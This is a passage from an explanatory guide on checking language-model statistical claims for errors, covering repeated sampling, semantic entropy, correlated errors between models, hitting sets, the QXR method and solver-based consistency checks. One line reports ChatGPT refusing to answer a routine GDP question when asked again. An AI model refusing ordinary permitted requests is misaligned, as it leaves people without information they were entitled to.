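Someone without the answer key can't tell which rewording worked, so the 62% is less encouraging than it sounds. The right answer was usually in the minority, produced by only 13 to 17% of the rewordings on a typical question of this kind.

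When the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the share of errors where the models stayed confident and wrong under every condition fell from 36% to 4%. Adding this invitation takes little effort, but the errors that remain are harder to catch. Detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of them.

### British GDP in 1973

A small experiment shows what repeated questions look like with real statistics. For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked about a dozen chatbots and search tools for the quarterly percentage change in UK GDP in 1973. They took the answer from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) as correct:

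| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama without web access, first run | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama without web access, second run | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

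Most of the tools gave wrong figures or none, and nearly all the wrong figures were believable. Perplexity gave different figures each time, and ChatGPT refused to answer when asked again.

Some of the errors may be outdated official figures rather than inventions. ChatGPT's answer differs from the official one only in the first two quarters, which ONS appears to have revised since 2018. In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blames most of the errors on searches that led to old web pages.

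Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter and "3.7% or 13.2%" for the last. Although these figures look wildly wrong, the 3.7% may be a correct figure for the change since the same quarter a year earlier, because the official quarterly changes multiply to 1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037. If so, the summary gave an annual change in place of a quarterly one, much like giving a refined marriage rate when someone asks for a crude one.

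The experiment can't show how often such errors happen, because it covers one question, on two days in June 2025, with only a few repeats. All the Llama runs were also in one conversation, so the model's input included its earlier answers. Fresh conversations might have produced more or less variation. Search tools have changed a lot since then. Nellis told Research Live that by September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary were giving the same answer.

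### From agreement to truth

Disagreement shows that something is wrong, provided the answers are about the same quantity. Many people also draw the opposite conclusion and trust an answer because it never changes. Written out, their argument is:

1. If a model hasn't learned a fact, its answers will vary.
2. This model's answers don't vary.
3. So it has learned an answer.
4. The answers that models learn are true.
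5. So this answer is true.

A model can guess and still give the same answer every time, for example by using the national rate for a town it has no data on. The amount of variation also depends on the temperature. In the five-answer example, the ages 25, 27 and 22 had probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If each age is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. The entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.60, although the model itself has not changed.

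The assumption that learned answers are true is wrong whenever the training text repeats a mistake or an outdated figure. A model that has learned old GDP figures perfectly will give them every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little, so they look more doubtful than the errors.

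Their other main result, which doesn't follow from the definition, is that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, comparing repeated answers will miss a growing share of their errors.

### Five answers are not five witnesses

For many questions, agreement between repeated answers makes an answer more probable without proving it. Semantic entropy would not have reached 0.79 otherwise. How much agreement raises the probability depends on whether the answers are independent.

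Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mean age at marriage was 25, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each witness is three times as likely to say 25 if it is true as if it is false. For n independent witnesses who all say 25:

odds afterwards = odds before × 3ⁿ

Five witnesses raise the odds to 243 to 9, or a probability of 96%. If four of them copied the fifth, the five count as one witness, and the probability is 25%. If each witness is just as likely to say 25 when it is false as when it is true, each one multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 3, and the probability stays at 10% however many agree.

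The witness calculation requires that, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one answer doesn't help predict the others. Answers from one model fail this condition, even in fresh conversations with new random choices, because they all come from the same learned probabilities. If a mistake in the training text makes the model answer 25 in 90% of conversations, five answers will all be 25 about 59% of the time. A thousand answers would give a more precise estimate of that 90%, but no more evidence about the age at which people married.

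Asking different models should help, since they may have different faults. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B. They also trained a detector on the hidden states of the model that gave the answer, and its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Adding the hidden states of a second model that read the same answer raised the range to 0.79–0.93.

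But models can also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority vote was sometimes wrong even when a model had given the right answer.

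The 87% and the 9.6% measure different things. The legal study looked only at models that had already failed and had few wrong options to choose from, so some of their answers would have matched by chance. Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those the second model got right. The true overlap between two models will depend on the subject and on how much training text they share.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for majority voting assume independent errors. Treating correlated votes as independent can make weak evidence look strong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined panels of models that judge which of two systems is better. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared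 errors did not. Of the panels it tried, those that mixed leading commercial models with downloadable ones provided the most independent information. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about agreement between models, but it also treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition.

### When different claims fit together

The witnesses so far all made the same claim, but a page of statistics contains different claims that may support one another, such as late marriage, few children and slow growth. A better fit between these claims doesn't necessarily make them more likely to be true.

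The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann examined this idea in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, each of n claims comes from its own source. The sources are equally reliable, and what each one reports depends only on whether its own claim is true. Then:

probability that all n claims are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Here a₀ is the probability, before any source reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. x is the probability that a source asserts a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it asserts the claim if it is true. A low x means the source is reliable, and an x of 1 means its reports are useless as evidence.

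Two invented sets of three claims show what can happen:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability that all are true, x = 0.1 | 61% | 65% |
| Probability that all are true, x = 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Both sets start with the same 5% chance of being entirely true. Set B ends up more probable when the sources are reliable, and set A does when they are poor. So whichever set a coherence measure ranks higher will be less probable at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann used such cases to prove that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when the sets start out equally probable and the sources are equally reliable.

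Erik Olsson reached a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for witnesses whose reliability is uncertain. He also stressed that agreement can raise the probability of a claim only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone.

The figures on a generated page are seldom independent, because a good model fits each new figure to the earlier ones. Their agreement may therefore show only that the model is good at making figures consistent. Equally close agreement between figures from separate surveys would be much better evidence that the figures are accurate.

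### Stable answers that cannot all be true

Repeating each question separately doesn't test whether the answers are compatible. For example, if a model always gives the same four inputs, mixed from the late-marriage and early-marriage traditions, and always says that the population was constant, semantic entropy is 0 for all five questions. But the answers can't all be true, because those inputs would make the population grow about 66-fold in two centuries.

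Another model writes each page from one of two traditions, chosen at random with equal probability. The figures on every page are consistent with each other, but semantic entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 for each of the four inputs. A detector that repeats single questions would therefore flag this model and pass the one whose figures are impossible every time.

A checker can see the difference only by comparing answers to different questions. Comparing them two at a time can still miss the conflict, because any two of the first model's five answers could be true together.

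## Finding the conflict in a set of claims

Suppose a page on Eastmere gives its residents' ages in three different paragraphs: 40% are under 30, 50% are 30 to 64, and 20% are 65 or older. These add up to 110%, so the three claims are jointly impossible. A pairwise check, which compares claims two at a time, finds nothing wrong:

- 40% + 50% = 90%, which leaves 10% for the oldest group.
- 40% + 20% = 60%, which leaves 40% for the middle group.
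- 50% + 20% = 70%, which leaves 30% for the youngest group.

Every pair fits some possible town, but no town fits all three.

Comparing claims three at a time would find this conflict, but some conflicts involve more than three claims. The five claims about the population that stayed level for two centuries can't all be true, but any four of them could be. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such conflicts can involve many more claims. Suppose three people were all born in 2001 or 2002, and a text claims, for each pair, that their birth years differ. Any two of these three claims can be true, but not all three. With ten people and nine possible years, there are 45 such claims, and dropping any one removes the conflict.

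### Minimal conflicting sets and hitting sets

The three age claims are a minimal conflicting set, which is a group of claims that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. The claim that 62% of households own their home is not part of this set, because the age claims conflict with or without it.

A hitting set is a group of claims that includes at least one member of every minimal conflicting set. If the ages are the page's only conflict, any one of the three age claims is a hitting set by itself. Deleting a hitting set always leaves a consistent text, because any conflict among the remaining claims would contain a minimal conflicting set with no member in the hitting set, which the definition rules out.

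*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) traces both ideas to work on fault diagnosis, including a 1987 paper by Raymond Reiter. In that work, a hitting set is a list of parts whose failure would explain everything wrong with a machine.

More claims can narrow down the suspects. Suppose the page also says that 80% of residents are under 65. This agrees with the 20% who are 65 or older, but not with the 40% and 50%, which put 90% of residents under 65. The page now has two minimal conflicting sets:

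- 40%, 50% and 20%
- 40%, 50% and 80%

The smallest hitting sets are the 40% alone and the 50% alone. Deleting only the 20% no longer works, because it leaves the second conflict. But the smallest repair isn't necessarily the right one, since the model may have calculated the 80% from a wrong 20%.

### A minimum number of false claims

A text contains at least as many false claims as its smallest hitting set has members. The proof is short:

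1. True claims all describe the same real world, so they can't be jointly impossible.
2. Every minimal conflicting set therefore contains at least one false claim.
3. The false claims in the text, taken together, are therefore a hitting set.
4. No hitting set has fewer members than the smallest one, so the text has at least that many false claims.

The minimum is one for the ages and two for the three ownership rates that a model gave in separate conversations (62%, 55% and 70%). Each rate conflicts with the other two, so a hitting set has to include at least two of them.

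The proof gives only the minimum number of false claims, so it doesn't identify which ones are false or rule out there being more. All three age claims could be wrong, and so could the ownership rate, although it conflicts with none of the other claims. For a page of invented figures that are consistent with each other, the minimum is zero, however many are false.

The proof also depends on the conflicts being real. If the 20% is a share of households and the other two figures are shares of residents, all three can be true. A careful checker would therefore treat the assumption that all three are shares of the same people as a fourth claim, which might be the false one.

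Finding the smallest hitting set is easy for a page with a dozen figures, since a program can try all 4,096 combinations. But He and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A simpler method is to count conflicts that share no claims. Each contains at least one false claim, so the count gives a minimum number of false claims. If the page with the impossible ages also lists 62% of households as owners and 45% as renters, at least two of its claims are false.

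### How QXR isolates a conflict

He and colleagues developed a method called QXR for finding and removing conflicts in ordinary prose. A language model acts as the judge. It reads a group of claims and answers only "CONSISTENT" or "INCONSISTENT". The method repeats three steps:

1. The judge reads all the claims. If it finds them consistent, the process ends.
2. Otherwise, a search algorithm gives the judge smaller groups to read until it has isolated a minimal conflicting set.
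3. The program deletes a small hitting set and returns to the first step.

For the second step, splitting the claims into halves and having the judge read each half separately would miss any conflict between claims in different halves. Suppose a page has 30 claims and three of them, in random positions, form its only conflict. The chance that all three are in the same half is 2 × 455/4,060, or 22%, so this method would miss the conflict 78% of the time. It would miss a conflict of five claims 96% of the time.

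QXR uses QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. It also splits the claims into halves, but it keeps the rest of the claims in front of the judge while it searches one half. Suppose the first half of a page gives the 40% and the 50%, and the second half gives the 20% and the home ownership rate. The search then runs as follows:

1. The judge finds the whole page inconsistent, so it contains a conflict.
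2. The algorithm keeps the second half and tries leaving out claims from the first. The conflict disappears without the 40%, and also without the 50%, so both are part of it.
3. It then keeps those two and tries leaving out claims from the second half. The conflict disappears without the 20% but remains without the ownership rate.
4. The minimal conflicting set is therefore the 40%, the 50% and the 20%.

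On a longer page, the algorithm can discard many claims at once. If the judge still finds a conflict after the algorithm has left out ten claims, the search can continue without all ten. This keeps the number of judgments low:

number of judgments ≤ constant × I × m × k × log N

Here N is the number of claims, k is the size of the largest conflict that the search isolates, I is the number of rounds, and m is the number of groups the user wants to check separately (1 for a whole page). With 30 claims and a conflict of three, k × log₂ N is about 15 per round. Checking every pair would take 435 judgments and still miss the conflict, and checking every group of three would take 4,060.

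No method could do much better. Thirty claims allow 4,060 possible three-claim conflicts, and no yes-or-no judgment is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining. Finding the right one therefore takes at least 12 judgments in the worst case, even if you already know that there is exactly one conflict and that it involves three claims.

These guarantees assume a reliable judge. Rodler (2020) gave the first published proof that the algorithm works in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*. The proof requires that adding claims to an inconsistent group never makes it consistent. This always holds in logic, but it may not hold for a language model's answers. A model might call the three ages inconsistent, then call the group consistent when an irrelevant fourth claim is added. If the model has no separate reasoning stage, the one-word answer also leaves it no room to write out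 a sum. For figures, a program that does the arithmetic would be a better judge, and the search would work the same way.

The third step is also simpler in practice than it sounds. When QXR checks a whole page as one group, each round finds only one conflict, so the program uses a fixed rule to pick a single claim from it as the hitting set. On the page with four age claims, it might delete the 20%, find that the 40%, 50% and 80% still conflict, and delete one of those as well, even though deleting only the 40% would have been enough.

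### QXR compared with a single judgment

A simpler alternative is to give a model all the claims once and ask for the largest consistent subset. He and colleagues compared QXR with this method on three tests. Two used pages of about 30 claims from the fact-checking datasets VitaminC and FEVER. The VitaminC pages contained two to six planted contradictions, based on small edits to Wikipedia. In the third test, RAMDocs, a search for one question had retrieved passages that supported conflicting answers.

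In the table, recall is the share of the claims in a largest consistent set that the method kept. Precision is the share of the kept claims that belong to that set.

| Test and model | Single judgment, precision | Single judgment, recall | QXR, precision | QXR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.997 | 0.617 | 0.975 | 0.957 |
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
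| VitaminC, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.962 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.854 |

The average VitaminC page had 28 claims, 24 of which could stay. Sonnet 4.5 kept about 15 of those 24 in a single judgment and about 23 with QXR. He et al. call the first result over-pruning, meaning that the model detects a problem but deletes far more claims than necessary.

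On VitaminC, keeping all 28 claims gives a precision of about 0.86 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.92. Six of the seven models scored lower than that with a single judgment. With QXR, all seven scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so the method improves on keeping every claim, though by less than the comparison with a single judgment suggests.

The jump for Opus 4.6 needs particular caution. Its precision of 0.654 is well below the 0.86 it would get by keeping every claim, which is hard to explain by bad judgment alone. The model also did almost perfectly on FEVER. He and colleagues suggest that VitaminC's contradictions are subtler. Some answers may also have failed for reasons unrelated to consistency, since the prompt required the model to write out every kept claim in full and in a particular format.

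The single judgment sometimes did better. On FEVER, Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.989 with a single judgment and 0.964 with QXR. On RAMDocs, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.882 with a single judgment and 0.870 with QXR, though the other four models in that test did better with QXR. The single judgment also had higher precision in 11 of the 14 comparisons on VitaminC and FEVER, so someone who cares more about removing every contradiction than about keeping good claims might prefer it.

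Small differences between the scores mean little. When He and colleagues repeated the single judgment with the same plain prompt on part of the VitaminC data, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.915 to 0.958, almost the same as QXR's 0.960 on the full data. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score fell from 0.912 to 0.806. More elaborate prompts, including instructions to reason step by step, did not reliably improve the scores.

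Every planted conflict in VitaminC was between two claims. A pairwise check could in principle have found all of them with 378 comparisons per page, but He and colleagues did not run one. QXR was developed mainly to find conflicts that pairwise checks miss, and this test therefore doesn't show that it can. Some FEVER conflicts may involve more than two claims, because the evidence against a claim can consist of several sentences, but the results don't separate these from the pairs.

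The scoring also accepts any smallest repair, so deleting a true claim instead of the planted claim that contradicts it counts as a success. The scores measure how well QXR makes a text consistent while keeping most of it, and they would be just as high if QXR always kept the false claim in each pair.

### Rules, pairs and coherence graphs

Earlier systems started with a list of constraints, then searched for the best set of answers. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used 2,612 constraints about animals and plants, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, thousands of yes-or-no questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. A program then changed answers to minimize a total penalty. Each broken constraint added to the penalty, as did each changed answer, with a larger penalty for changing a confident answer than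 a doubtful one.

For example, Macaw's answers included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate." Marking the plant claim false would have broken other constraints, including one based on the answer that a pine is a tree, so the program correctly marked the vertebrate claim false. The constraints raised the F1 score of the answers from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100.

The program could also change a correct answer to a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak constraints then supported the claim that a rat is a cat, and together they outweighed the strong constraint against it.

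Writing constraints by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh et al., 2022) instead uses a natural language inference model to judge pairs of answers. In the paper's example, a language model's most likely answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. Tbilisi can't be the capital of both, so the paper's system, ConCoRD, changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the language model's second choice.

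On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of a version of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914. Using the hand-written constraints instead made the answers slightly more consistent, but the F1 was only 0.862. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. ConCoRD can't represent the conflict between the three age groups, since it only has constraints between pairs of claims.

Coherence graphs have the same limitation, though they allow for degrees of conflict. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, has a language model rate pairs of claims from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). A program then divides the claims into two groups, one to accept and one to reject. The score for a division is:

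coherence = −(sum of the ratings between claims in different groups)

Suppose claims A and B support each other (+1), and C conflicts with both (−1 each). Putting A and B in one group and C in the other scores −(−1 − 1) = 2. Separating A from B and C scores −(1 − 1) = 0, as does keeping all three together. The best division therefore separates C from the other two.

Every pair of the three age claims is compatible, so no pair has a negative rating. No division can then score above 0, so the method accepts all three claims even though they total 110%. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) acknowledge that the classical graphs have no natural way to relate three or more claims, and they propose an extension that provides one.

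Pair ratings can still sometimes reveal a three-way conflict, as an earlier experiment shows. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) used the claims that the earth is flat, that the earth has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. Any two of these could be true together, but ChatGPT 4 sometimes gave the first and third a middling rating, with the explanation that they might imply a red sky on earth. That rating relied on the background fact that the sky is blue. A model has no such background facts about the ages of people in an invented town, or in most real small towns.

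### A scorer trained on whole sets

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, trained a small model to judge whole sets directly. One of their examples is a text that says a train arrives at either 8 or 9, that it does not arrive at 8, and that it does not arrive at 9. Their model, SC-Energy, reads all the statements together and returns one number, the energy, which should be low for consistent sets. For each pair of a consistent and an inconsistent set, training reduces the following loss:

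loss = max(0, energy of consistent set − energy of inconsistent set + margin)

With a margin of 1, energies of 1 and 3 give a loss of 0 because the gap between them is larger than the margin. Energies of 1 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.5, so training would push them further apart. Song and colleagues also combined sets so that the model learned to give a higher energy to a text with two conflicts than to a text with one.

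They tested this on two datasets. In Set-LConVQA, every inconsistent set contains a pair of contradictory answers, such as that a desk is brown and that it is pink. In Set-SNLI, some conflicts appear only when three or more sentences are together. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for consistent sets and the F1 for inconsistent ones:

| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
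| GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, whole set | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Pairwise checks did badly even on Set-LConVQA, where they could have found every conflict, because a single false alarm is enough to mark a whole set as inconsistent. If a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 36% of consistent pages with 10 claims and 99% of those with 30.

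SC-Energy's high scores depend on training with sets similar to the ones it is tested on. A version trained only on Set-LConVQA scored 0.432 on Set-SNLI, close to the 0.416 from giving every set the same answer. Training it on 200 Set-SNLI examples as well raised the score to 0.727. The training sets contained everyday sentences and simple logic, so there is little reason to expect SC-Energy to detect that three percentages add up to 110%.

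Song and colleagues also tested SC-Energy on sets of GPT-4o's own answers to related questions about cause and effect. Of these sets, 51.1% were consistent. SC-Energy judged 68.7% of the sets correctly, while GPT-4o judged 59.9% correctly when it checked itself. Both scores are low, but GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may check themselves much better.

### Answers that go round in circles

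A model can also produce three-way conflicts when comparing items. If it says Ann was born before Ben, Ben before Cat, and Cat before Ann, any two of these claims can be true, but not all three. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for such circles by asking models to compare every pair in a list, such as the birth dates of 20 historical figures. They scored each model by the share of comparisons that would have to change for all of them to fit a single order.

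DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.05% for recent figures such as Steve Jobs and 9.5% for more distant ones such as medieval poets. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 3.7% and 14.7%, respectively. Smaller models scored between 26% and 84% on the same lists. These models are all from 2025 or earlier.

The comparisons that would have to change are a hitting set, because they include at least one from every circle. The size of the smallest such set is the minimum number of wrong answers. Finding that set is too slow in general, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation that can include more comparisons than necessary. The true minimum may therefore be lower than their scores suggest.

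The repair method recovered almost all of the true order when a small share of correct comparisons were reversed at random. Real errors are seldom random, though, and consistent claims can still be false. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could have a perfectly consistent picture of a world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre.

A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still often be wrong. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models order the events in a story. One DeepSeek model almost never contradicted itself but got 24.7% of its answers wrong. Making the answers consistent raised accuracy by 5.8 to 13.9 percentage points for the four main models. A score that gives rare and common relations between events equal weight hardly changed, so most of the gain was probably in the common ones.

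Asking all the questions at once can remove contradictions without making the answers more accurate. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes a test with six questions about each legal case, including the deadline, the date of the claim and the number of days it was late. When GPT-5.4 answered each question separately, its answers conflicted in four of seven cases. When it answered them together, the answers never conflicted, but it got four verdicts right instead of five. Seven cases are too few to show that accuracy fell, but there was no sign of improvement.

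A program can also check for conflicts as the answers arrive. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes tracking the commitments in a model's answers to related questions, and making the smallest possible repair when a new answer cannot be true together with the earlier ones. This finds the conflict early but doesn't show whether the new answer or an older one is wrong.

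### Which claim to drop

A checker that knows how reliable each claim is can do better than deleting one at random. Suppose that, before anyone adds up the ages, the 40% and the 50% each have a 10% chance of being false and the 20% has a 40% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one is false is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 51.4%

The total of 110% shows that at least one of the claims is false. Given that, the chance that the 20% figure is false rises from 40% to 78% (0.4/0.514, where 0.514 is the prior chance that at least one claim is false). The chance that each of the others is false rises to 19%. The 20% figure is the obvious one to delete, but it still has a 22% chance of being true.

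He and his colleagues suggest building such information into QXR by setting a penalty for deleting each claim, with higher penalties for more reliable claims. The program would then look for the hitting set with the lowest total penalty instead of the smallest set. Coherence graphs need similar information, because the formula gives the same score whichever of the two groups the user accepts. Huntsman settles this by accepting the group that contains a well-established fact.

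Without such information, the smallest hitting set can work like a majority vote. Suppose three websites copy a preliminary estimate that 55% of Eastmere's households owned their home in 2021, and a fourth gives the final census figure of 62%. The 62% conflicts with each of the other three claims, which agree with one another, so the smallest hitting set is the 62% alone. A program that deletes as few claims as possible would therefore remove the only true one.

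Giving the census figure a deletion cost of 5 and each copy a cost of 1 solves the problem for three copies, but not for six, because many weak claims can outweigh a strong one, as in the rat and cat example. Treating all the copies as one source works better if the checker can identify them as copies.

He and colleagues warn that automatic deletion can suppress valid minority evidence, since a conflict may reflect a real disagreement between sources. Two statements may also only seem to conflict. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tests models on an alternative to deletion, which is finding an explanation that would make both statements true. For the ownership rates, a model might suggest that one counts households and the other counts residents. This could keep a true claim from being deleted, but a model can just as easily make up an explanation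 for a false one, so someone needs to check the explanation against the sources.

Showing the reader the whole minimal conflicting set is often safer than deleting part of it. The set also shows which figures are worth looking up. If a census table confirms that 20% of Eastmere's residents are 65 or older, the 40% or the 50% must be wrong. If it also confirms that 40% are under 30, the 50% is wrong, and the true share of residents aged 30 to 64 is 40%.

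## Checking figures with equations and edit rules

When the claims are figures, ordinary code can check their consistency in place of the language model that QXR uses. But code can't read prose, so a language model or a person first has to convert the text into numbers and rules.

The procedure has six steps:

| Step | Who does it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract each figure with its unit, population, place and date | Language model | It misses a figure or attaches it to the wrong group |
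| Convert the figures to common definitions | Model identifies the definition, code converts | It takes a refined marriage rate for a crude one |
| Write the constraints | Model or person | A rule is missing, or has exceptions |
| Give each figure a range | Code, with fixed rules for rounding and for words like "about" | Narrow ranges cause false alarms, wide ones hide errors |
| Look for values that satisfy every constraint | Solver | It runs out of time on a hard problem |
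| Report the conflicting figures | Code, with a model to explain them | The explanation blames the wrong figure |

A solver is a program that takes a list of unknown quantities, a range for each, and the constraints that link them. If it finishes, it either finds values that fit the ranges and constraints or shows that none exist. Allowing for rounding, Eastmere's 62% owning could be 61.5 to 62.5%, and its 45% renting could be 44.5 to 45.5%. The two shares can't total more than 100%, but their lowest possible total is 106%, so no values work.

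### Getting the figures off the page

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a checker for scientific papers. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each read the paper and list the numerical statements that code can verify, along with where each number appears. They label each statement with one of eleven kinds of check, such as whether a table column adds up to its printed total or whether a figure in the abstract matches the body. A fixed function for each kind of check then does the arithmetic.

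If only one model lists a statement, the system sets it aside as unverified. This keeps out some misreadings, but it also excludes some checkable statements. If each model independently found 90% of the checkable statements, only 81% would appear on both lists. GPT-5.5 therefore reads the whole paper again, looking for errors that both lists missed.

Code can also confirm that an extracted number appears in the source. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a collection of solar-cell measurements that a language model extracts from research papers. To check an extracted efficiency of 21.3%, a program searches the source paper and accepts "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". This catches many invented numbers, but it can't confirm that a number belongs to the right solar cell.

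The database therefore also uses an equation from physics:

efficiency = current density × voltage × fill factor / power of the incoming light

The fill factor is the share of current times voltage that a solar cell can deliver as power. An entry passes if its reported efficiency is within 0.2 percentage points of the calculated one. Of the 4,279 entries that the model extracted, 99.6% pass, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries made by hand. The system already enforces the equation when it adds the model's entries, so the higher pass rate doesn't show that the model is more accurate than people. Most of the model's failed entries have the wrong lighting conditions, which makes the calculated efficiency too low even if the reported one is right.

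Some systems also have a model write a calculation for code to run. *Evidence First, Arithmetic Second* (2026) describes a system in which, in one version, a model lists the relevant facts and units from a document and writes an arithmetic expression, which Python evaluates to 40 digits. The model may still pick the wrong quantities, for example by counting a promised payment as already paid. *LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, has a second model compare each formula with the rule it should express. The system generates a new formula if they don't match, but the second model may miss the same mistake.

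### The level population, with ranges

The invented country whose population stayed level for two centuries is a good test of the procedure, because its figures are all approximate. The constraint is the formula from the earlier section on marriage and mortality:

net reproduction rate = m × (40 − a)/i × 0.488 × s

The earlier check of this example allowed only for rounding. The ranges below are mostly wider:

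| Input | Figure in the text | Range | End that lowers the rate | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, women who marry | 95% | 90–98% | 90% | −5% |
| a, age at marriage | 18 | 17–19 | 19 | −5% |
| i, years between births | 3 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.5 | −14% |
| s, girls who survive to the mean age of childbearing | 70% | 65–75% | 65% | −7% |

The rate rises with m and s and falls with a and i, so its lowest possible value is:

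0.90 × (40 − 19)/3.5 × 0.488 × 0.65 = 1.71

The opposite ends give the highest value, 3.30.

"Level" needs a range too. If the population could have grown or shrunk by up to a fifth over the two centuries, the rate must have been between 0.97 and 1.03. This doesn't overlap with 1.71 to 3.30, so the claim fails even with the wider ranges. At 1.71, the lowest rate in that range, the population would have grown by 1.8% a year, or about 38-fold over the two centuries.

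If we also allow for error in the formula, and let the true rate be up to 30% below its result, the minimum falls to 1.20, which is still too high.

Calculating from the ends of the ranges is safe here because each quantity appears only once in the formula. Suppose instead that 60 to 64% of households own their home, so 36 to 40% don't. Adding the two ranges gives 96 to 104%, although the total is always 100%. A solver avoids this by treating the ownership rate as one unknown wherever it appears. Otherwise, the ranges become too wide and the checker misses conflicts.

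A solver can also calculate how far each figure would have to move if the other three stayed within their ranges. To bring the rate down to 1.03, 54% of women would have to marry, or they would have to marry at age 27.4, or births would have to be 5.8 years apart, or 39% of girls would have to survive. The survival figure is the most plausible of these.

### The fewest fields to change

Statistical offices have long had the same problem with survey forms. When a record breaks an edit rule, someone has to decide which answer to change. In 1976, the statisticians Fellegi and Holt proposed changing the fewest fields needed to make the record satisfy every rule. Offices can also give reliable fields a higher weight, which makes the method less likely to change them.

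Suppose a record says that a woman was born in 1962, married in 1958 and lost her husband in 1970. There are two rules:

- Nobody marries before the age of 15.
- Nobody loses a spouse before marrying.

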